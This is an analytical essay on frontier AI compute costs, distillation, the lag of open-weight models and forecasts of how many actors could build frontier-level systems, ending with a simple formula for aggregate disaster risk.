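Reaching the frontier therefore probably doesn't require a giant training run, at least for a developer with Anthropic's methods. But at the same efficiency, Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about four days, using only about 1% of the company's annual computing capacity. Much of the rest serves customers, but a great deal is available for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

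Compute would still keep small teams out, mainly by limiting how many methods they can discover rather than by making the final training run unaffordable. A team that obtained Anthropic's methods and data could avoid most of the expense, so secrecy is a more important barrier than it would be if every frontier model needed a run costing billions of dollars.

Smaller runs also make AI development harder to monitor. backslashN worries that some proposed international agreements depend on watching every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. By the calculation above, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million.

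### Could a team rent enough chips?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips. It estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

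The medians of Epoch AI's newer estimates for the five labs, published in September 2026, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of 16 million but just over half of 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but depends on how quickly data centres install new chips.

If the figure of 16 million is right, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five labs. Epoch AI thinks their likely uses include smaller AI developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, and systems that recommend posts and ads. A new customer would have to outbid some of these users or wait for new chips.

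At $2.50 an hour, an H100-equivalent costs about $22,000 a year to rent. The table shows what different amounts of compute would cost at that price.

| Compute, in H100-equivalents | Comparison | Annual rent |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | The example team | $260 million |
| 120,000 | A tenth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 | $2.6 billion |
| 1,200,000 | Anthropic's at the end of 2025 | $26 billion |
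| 10,000,000 | Everything outside the five labs | $220 billion |

A tenth of Anthropic's compute would take only about 1% of the chips outside the five labs, so enough chips exist for a small team to rent. The obstacle is raising $2.6 billion a year to rent them. Few investors would give a hundred people that much without expecting them to become a frontier lab.

Large purchases would also push prices up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes more chips, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a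 large premium.

A large training run also needs fast connections between chips, which thousands of spare chips scattered around the world do not have. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, networking between servers accounted for 17% of the hardware and energy cost of a run, while the AI chips accounted for only 44%.

The share of chips outside the leading labs may shrink. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple their supply every year while the world's total triples, giving them about 80% of the total within five years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this pace to last, because once the leaders use most of the world's chips, they can grow only about as fast as chip production does. It estimates that this production grows about 2.5-fold a year, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

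Until then, a team with a fixed budget falls behind quickly. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if rental prices fell to match, the team could afford about 1.3 times as much compute the next year. If the leader quadrupled its compute over that year, a team that started with a tenth of the leader's compute would end with about 3%.

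## Will automated research widen or narrow the leaders' advantage?

A small team's share of the world's compute may shrink, but its models can still improve, because a given amount of compute achieves more each year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Automated research should make such costs fall faster. Whether that helps small teams catch up depends mainly on how soon they learn the new methods.

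### The access effect and the performance effect

More efficient methods lower the cost of a given capability (the access effect) and raise the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with two imaginary capabilities, X and Y. By the time a smaller company can afford to train a model with X, the biggest spender may already have the more powerful Y.

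Efficiency gains therefore spread old capabilities to more developers without removing the leaders' advantage. This conclusion assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all get the same efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains. But the leaders' spending has grown faster than everyone else's and they keep some methods secret, which widens their advantage. Other developers can narrow it by buying access to the leaders' models or downloading open-weight ones.

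The value of a lead also depends on the task. A lead matters little where performance is near its ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits. It matters more at a threshold, where a slightly better model can suddenly do something new, because only the leader has that ability until costs fall. Automated research could be such a threshold, since the first lab with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could use it to pull further ahead while others waited for costs to fall. Heim and Pilz add that in direct contests, such as trading or lawsuits, even a slightly better model can win most of the rewards.

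### How long would a team with less compute have to wait?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

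The three Llama generations gave quite different values of *k*, so the estimate ranges from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold a year. The central estimate of 6-fold lies between the older estimate of about 3-fold and MIRI's 16- to 60-fold.

The table shows how long a team with less compute would need to reach a level the leader has already reached, if both budgets stay constant. If automated research doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two years of gains, and efficiency would rise 36-fold a year.

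| Efficiency gains | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold a year for everyone | 15 months | 31 months |
| 36-fold a year for everyone | 8 months | 15 months |
| For one year, 36-fold for the leader but 6-fold for the team | 27 months | 43 months |

If automated research doubles the speed of progress for everyone, a small team waits half as long to match a given frontier model. But the frontier also advances twice as fast, so the team gets no closer to the leader in capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a team with a tenth of the leader's compute is 0.39 units of capability behind (0.168 × ln 10) at any pace of progress, which is about two thirds of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

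The last row of the table drops the assumption that outsiders learn the leader's new methods. After a year, the leader's methods are 36 times as efficient as they were, and the team's only 6 times. The gap in effective compute grows from tenfold to 60-fold, which would take the team 27 months to close at its own pace. Faster research therefore lengthens the wait unless the leader's methods spread, in which case it shortens it.

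A team's lag also depends on how its compute budget changes. If its share of the leader's compute fell from a tenth to 3%, it would go from 15 months behind to about 23. If it always kept a tenth, it would trail by only about eight months, because its compute would grow with the leader's, and frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year when growth in compute is included.

A small team could have to wait longer than any of these estimates. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, but MIT FutureTech's research suggests that new methods help large training runs more than small ones.

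### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI considers it the most plausible way for labs with little compute to keep up, and guesses that it reduces the compute they need several-fold. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the sixfold annual gain, so this reduction would come on top of it.

DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, a technique called distillation. This cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. The difference suggests that distillation takes much less compute to transfer narrow skills than broad ability.

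The scores also fall as the student model gets smaller, especially on the harder tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest. Active parameters are those a model uses for each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
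| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Evidence about broader ability is weaker. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

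Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

If distillation cut the compute requirement fivefold, a team with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to make up only a factor of two. Its wait would fall from 15 months to about 5. A team with a hundredth would still wait about 20 months.

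Distillation can help a team catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because the leader's model has to exist before another model can be trained on its outputs. It also does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. A team that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of tasks would probably still have to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

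### Copying what the leaders have shown to be possible

Once a lab shows that something works, others know it is worth attempting. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small group of academics came close to reproducing it despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

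AlphaFold is a poor guide to copying a frontier language model because it needed so little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training it took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Each run cost a few hundred dollars, so a university group could afford to try many versions at full scale, which nobody with a small budget can do at 10^25 FLOP.

Agents should make it faster to copy known results. They do best on tasks like this, where the target is clear and a program can often check how close the team has come.

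But the leader keeps advancing while rivals try to catch up. Even if a rival understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version. Leaders can also copy from followers, particularly those that publish their models, and researchers move to the richest labs as well as away from them.

Theft could also close the gap. Stolen weights would give the thief a finished model, but stolen training methods are useful only to someone with the compute to apply them. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could steal a SAR's training recipe. Such a theft would help a rival state much more than a team of a hundred, because a government could find the compute.

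### What the leaders can keep to themselves

Automated research also gives the leaders new advantages. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought frontier labs gained a little from running more copies of the best models on their own research, and expected the gain to become much larger within a few years. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, mostly because of AI. Extra copies help only as far as a lab can divide its research into parallel tasks, but that limit probably doesn't affect labs much yet.

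Methods may also spread more slowly. They spread partly through researchers who change jobs, but Trammell points out that AIs that do research presumably won't be tempted to leave a lab and start a competitor. People will still supervise the work for some time and take what they know with them when they leave. But if AI does most of the research, each person may understand a smaller part of it.

Labs could also keep their strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers. Outsiders could then neither use those models for research nor distill them into their own. But withholding a model means giving up revenue that labs need to pay for chips, and a rival may soon sell something as good. A lab is most likely to give up that revenue when a model is worth more for doing research than as a product, as a SAR might be.

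Labs have been publishing less for years. In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security warned in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that capabilities would spread more slowly if labs withheld their algorithms. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a recent example of such secrecy.

### Can better methods make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that other labs probably can't get ahead of the leaders, because they would have to invent better methods than the leaders do. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to invent those methods, because they can run more experiments and hire better researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also developed many of the most important innovations, including Transformer-based language models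 and reasoning models.

Epoch AI admits that it has little evidence and does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also expects much bigger savings for teams that want only a narrow skill. Its conclusion concerns labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A small team with a hundredth of a leader's compute would have a much larger gap to close.

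Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as much. By a rough calculation, efficiency gains of sixfold a year would explain a factor of about 2.3 in training compute over that period. The remaining factor of about five would come from distillation, copying and Moonshot's own ideas.

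A fivefold saving fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation, but it could easily be a coincidence. If efficiency really rises 50-fold a year, ordinary progress explains most of the difference. Kimi K2.5, built by a company with a few hundred people, matched the previous summer's frontier with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, but by then GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher, above 153.

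### How far behind are open-weight models?

The latest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026). It takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and measures how long ago a closed model on public sale first reached that score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

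Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests hacking skills, including a simulated attack on a corporate network. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's data on task length.

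| Source | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
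| Mozilla | Task length | 4.4 |
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 |

The shortest estimates of the lag come from public benchmarks and are probably too low. Epoch AI says that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for these benchmarks, and that closed labs do not always release their best models. Its four-month estimate also uses a lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

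How Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks against leading models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a comparison of web design skills. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Distillation might explain such uneven results, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

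### Which way does the record point?

If other developers trailed the leaders by less time on private tests, that would be evidence that the leaders' advantage is narrowing, especially if the gap in capability shrank too. It would also be evidence of narrowing if a developer with far less compute reached a new capability before it had a leader's model to learn from. Signs of widening would include a growing capability gap, slower copying of secret advances, and labs' internal models improving faster than the ones they sell.

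Capabilities have spread faster than some experts expected. In 2024, CNAS projected that developers cut off from new chips would trail the frontier by two to three years if algorithms remained widely available. It assumed that efficiency doubled every eight or nine months and that older chips would make training about ten times as expensive by 2027. Chinese developers have instead stayed within months of the frontier. Efficiency may have risen faster than CNAS assumed, and Chinese labs have smuggled in chips, rented others abroad and distilled American models.

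The evidence for further narrowing since 2024 is mixed. AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by less in hacking than in 2025, but this result does not yet reflect how long they would take to match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. However, newer closed models seem to be doubling their task length every 3.6 months, which would leave the lag roughly unchanged.

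The time lag shows no clear trend on general indexes. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* puts that model about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier open-weight models, but adds that "the months are denser now". On Raschka's index, the best closed score rose by about 14 points between June and September 2026 and by about 31 points between September and December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in December, so it trailed by about 31 points. If the points are comparable, a three-month lag in September would have meant a gap less than half as large.

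The lag behind the leaders has stayed about the same or grown slightly, which is some evidence that the leaders' newest methods are not spreading fully. If they were, and relative compute had stayed the same, faster progress should have shortened the lag and left the capability gap unchanged. A widening compute gap could also explain why the lag has not shortened. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

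The gap also widens and narrows with each release. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points on its index in the first five months of 2026. By September 1 it had fallen to 5, according to Mozilla, but Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November. One large jump by a leader is weak evidence of a lasting change, so the next few open-weight releases will better show whether the advantage is widening.

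For many uses, the gap may not matter much. SemiAnalysis thinks that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. Someone who wants a useful model has little reason to train one from scratch, though the gap still matters to anyone trying to match the frontier.

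The open-weight lag measures how soon a small team can download a strong model, not how soon it could build one. The companies that train these models have hundreds of staff or more and far more compute than a small team, and they can stop releasing them. Meta has moved towards closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. However, Amazon released Ergo's weights in December 2026, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open-weight models but decided against it. If the releases stopped, a team with a hundredth of a leader's compute would wait about 20 months with distillation, or 31 without it.

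## How many actors could build frontier-level systems?

The number of actors able to build a strong model matters even while open-weight models are plentiful, because someone has to build a model before others can download it. An actor here is a company, government or other group that decides for itself what to train. Two forecasts from 2025 come closest to estimating how many such actors there will be, but both count models rather than actors and measure those models by training compute.

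### Two forecasts of model counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many models would exceed the training-compute thresholds that governments had begun to use in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and an American export framework of the time used a threshold of 10^26. The paper projected how much compute the world would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

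They also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, counting only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was then 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth in the yearly count.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of each year's largest training run, in FLOP, from the cost of the computing cluster, the performance of chips per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models will come out that year, meaning models that set a record, attract many citations or users, or matter historically. It distributes these models across sizes in the proportions seen from 2010 to 2024, after adjusting how many fall within a tenth of the largest run. Finally, it draws random samples from this distribution and counts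 the models above each threshold.

The median scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The other two scenarios show how much these counts could plausibly vary.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Of these, within a tenth of the largest run | All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
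| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone in 2030. Epoch AI expects all the world's AI data centres to have roughly 100 gigawatts by then, so it considers this scenario possible but unlikely.

### Why fixed and moving thresholds give such different answers

Training a model past a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper every year, even as frontier training runs get more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million at late-2026 rental prices. If rental prices fell as fast as performance per dollar rose, the same run would cost about $57 million four years later. The cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If that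 trend continued, they would cost 150 times as much after four years.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about five times as much compute as a run of 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After two more years at that rate, the largest run would use 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would be less than 1% of that. Most of the 235 models in Epoch AI's median scenario would be far behind the leaders in training compute.

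A developer stays above a moving threshold only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. Few can manage this, so the count stays small. A fixed threshold also counts developers that reach it after the leader has moved past it, so it measures late arrival, while a moving threshold comes closer to measuring parity. A headline such as "200 frontier models by 2030" confuses these two measures.

### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

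Forecasts of how many models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP look too high so far. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 such models by the start of 2026. In autumn 2025, Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, found only three that fell under *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers that have revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10 models by the start of 2027 may prove more accurate than its median forecast of 30.

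Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026, and one would be hard to make. Shen and Lim's three models seem to be GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, but Epoch AI elsewhere estimates GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model could be above or below the threshold. Epoch AI says the least certain estimates in its *AI Models* database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Guesses about the newest models are even less certain. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

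The forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks more accurate so far. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above that level and another 22 that might be. Developers had released the 33 in a little over two years, about 14 a year. They would need to release 20 a year until the end of 2028 to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, and 78 a year to reach the top. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. If that pace continued, the total would reach at least the bottom of the range. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the threshold as under review.

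Giant models are scarce partly because labs have put their compute into experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Anthropic researcher saying that a lab wants to be sure of its methods before committing to a long and costly run. It also reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

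Training compute is an imprecise test of whether a model is at the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 but falls below both thresholds. Aramco's Metabrain passed the lower threshold but was never a leading model.

### Models are not actors

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. OpenAI trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies trained more than half.

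If each developer trains two near-frontier models a year, which is a guess, Epoch AI's median of 11 models in 2030 would imply five or six actors. The conservative scenario would imply one or two, and the aggressive scenario 28. Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year would imply seven or eight.

Other evidence points to similar numbers today. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They reasoned that the law is aimed at models as capable as the most advanced ones, however much compute they took to train. Voluntary pledges give a somewhat higher figure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 20 companies had promised to publish safety policies for severe risks and 12 had done so. But signing a pledge costs much less than training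 a frontier model, and the 12 include Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, none of which has a model on Epoch AI's list.

Public counts also leave out secret models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November, the last of them much stronger than anything it had released. OpenAI had shown results for an unreleased model two weeks earlier. These models don't add to the number of actors, because public counts already include both companies. A secret government project would add one, but outsiders could only guess whether it existed.

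Derived models are a bigger problem for counting small teams. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch also leaves out variants that other people build from a published model. A hundred people who took the best open-weight model and improved it with their own reinforcement learning might get close to the frontier without appearing in either forecast. But they would depend on the original developer for most of the work, so whether they had "built" a frontier model is partly a matter of definition.

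Neither forecast treats skill as a separate limit. Epoch AI assumes that the number of notable models will keep growing 18% a year, as it has since 2010. Specialists were scarce throughout that period, so the trend already reflects that shortage. Automation should push the counts above the forecasts if the shortage was holding developers back, but should hardly change them if developers were mainly short of compute. Forecasts based only on past totals can't distinguish between these possibilities.

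### An estimate with skill as its own factor

A simple way to separate them is to multiply three numbers:

actors = (those with enough compute or money) × (share of these with the know-how) × (share of the remainder that try and that nobody stops).

Each share applies only to the actors left after the previous step. This matters because the organisations that can afford the chips, such as big technology companies, are also the most likely to employ people who can use them.

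A tenth of a leading lab's compute is a natural cut-off for "enough compute", since both forecasts use a tenth of the largest run. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. A tenth of that is $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Perhaps 40 organisations in the world could spend that much on AI if they wanted to, including the largest technology companies, some governments and a few very well-funded start-ups. The figure of 40 is invented, like the other numbers in the table, to show how the answer changes with different inputs.

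| Illustration | Enough compute or money | Know-how | Try and are not stopped | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill scarce | 40 | 20% | 75% | 6 |
| Skill automated, compute scarce | 40 | 90% | 40% | 14 |
| Skill automated, yesterday's frontier | 400 | 90% | 10% | 36 |

**If skill is scarce**, only a fifth of the 40 actors have people who can run frontier training, and most of those actors assign them to it. That leaves about as many actors as the five labs that lead in compute today.

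If AI automates the skill but compute stays scarce, anyone can buy agents as good as a lab's researchers, so about 90% of the 40 actors have the know-how. The rest might lack the unwritten methods, or sellers might refuse to supply them with agents. A smaller share tries, because a government or a bank that could now train a frontier model may still prefer to rent one.

If AI automated the skilled work and efficiency rose sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an actor with a hundredth of a leader's compute could match the level that the leaders reached 31 months earlier. That much compute costs $400 million to $500 million a year, which perhaps 400 organisations could afford. Few would build such a system, since they could probably download an equally good open-weight model.

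A small team could be one of the 36, but it is unlikely to be one of the 6 or the 14, because hardly any group of a hundred people can raise $4 billion a year.

### The cost of the target matters most

The skill-scarce case gives a count of 6 actors. Raising only the share with the know-how, from 20% to 90%, increases the count to 27. Raising only the number that can pay, from 40 to 400, increases it to 60. Lowering only the share that try, from 75% to 10%, reduces it to less than one.

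In this example, automating skill can multiply the answer by five at most, because the share starts at a fifth and cannot exceed 100%. The starting share can't be much lower, because at least five of the 40 organisations (12.5%) already train frontier models. Skill probably matters more among the 400, where fewer organisations employ specialists today, so automation may increase the number that arrive late more than the number that reach parity.

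Lower costs have no such ceiling. The figure of 400 assumes that each actor needs a hundredth of a leader's whole budget, most of which pays for experiments. An actor that could copy known methods and skip nearly all of those experiments would need little more than the final training run. For a frontier model that originally took 10^26 FLOP, that run would need only 10^24 FLOP after 31 months and cost about $2.8 million. Perhaps 4,000 organisations could pay for that, and if the same shares applied, 360 of them would succeed. Arcee's team of 30 has already done a run of about that size, though its methods were not as good as Anthropic's.

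The share of actors that try and are not stopped is the hardest to estimate. If the 400 and the 10% could each independently be off by a factor of five in either direction, the answer of 36 could easily be anywhere from 4 to 350.

Governments and chip owners have some control over this share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who wants to rent 100,000 chips will probably have to rent from one of these companies, which could refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, so refusals would be due to policy rather than a lack of chips.

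This control weakens as the target takes less compute to reach. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy 400 H100s for about four months, and a great many companies have 400 H100s. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would let developers publish their algorithms, assuming inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms would increase the number of actors able to build frontier-level systems.

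Slowing the leading labs could also increase the number of actors able to build frontier-level systems. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their compute and move much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. The paper estimates that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If the cap applied only to the largest labs, an actor 15 months behind could use that year to close most of the gap.

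### From automation dates to counts

An automation forecast gives a date for the leading lab. Estimating how many actors could build frontier-level systems also requires estimating how long it will take before outsiders can buy the same capability, how long they will then need to catch up, and how many could still afford to build such a system.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 can serve as the early case, and METR's simpler model, with a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research, as the late case. Suppose that outsiders can buy such an AI six months after the lab has it. Six months is the top of the range that Lifland and Jurkovic gave for the usual delay, and using the top seems reasonable because labs will be reluctant to sell such a model. The waits for actors with less compute, 15 and 31 months, start when the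 lab reaches the milestone.

The leaders' budgets will also have grown. The table assumes that they double from their late-2026 level by the early date and grow fivefold by the late one. Both assumptions are cautious, since Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year. The table also assumes that when the price doubles, half as many actors can pay. The two shares come from the illustrations with automated skill.

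| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab automates AI research | End of 2027 | End of 2032 |
| Outsiders can buy the same ability | Mid-2028 | Mid-2033 |
| Actors with a tenth of the compute match that first automated researcher | Spring 2029 | Spring 2034 |
| How many can pay for a tenth | 20 | 8 |
| How many succeed | 7 | 3 |
| Actors with a hundredth of the compute match it | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 |
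| How many can pay for a hundredth | 200 | 80 |
| How many succeed | 18 | 7 |

In this example, automation reaches fewer actors if it arrives later, because frontier compute has become more expensive in the meantime. This effect could disappear if AI made many more organisations rich enough to compete, a possibility the table doesn't include.

The results depend heavily on whether labs sell their automated researchers. If they never do and no open-weight equivalent appears, the know-how share stays at 20%. In the early case, there would then be three actors in spring 2029 (20 × 20% × 75%) instead of seven. Without an open-weight equivalent, others would also have a stronger reason to build their own. If 40% of the 200 tried, rather than 10%, and could buy the agents they needed, 72 would succeed by mid-2030.

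The number of actors that can eventually match the 2026 frontier depends little on the choice of forecast. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, mostly before agents could help. With or without a SAR, a similar fall would cut the cost of a 2026 training run from $280 million to about $470,000 by 2033, which thousands of organisations could afford.

### How the number of actors affects the risk

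Suppose that each actor able to build a frontier-level system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with it, by accident or on purpose, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* actors causes a disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5% with 5 actors and about 39% with 50. Keeping it at about 5% with 50 actors would require cutting each actor's risk to 0.1%.

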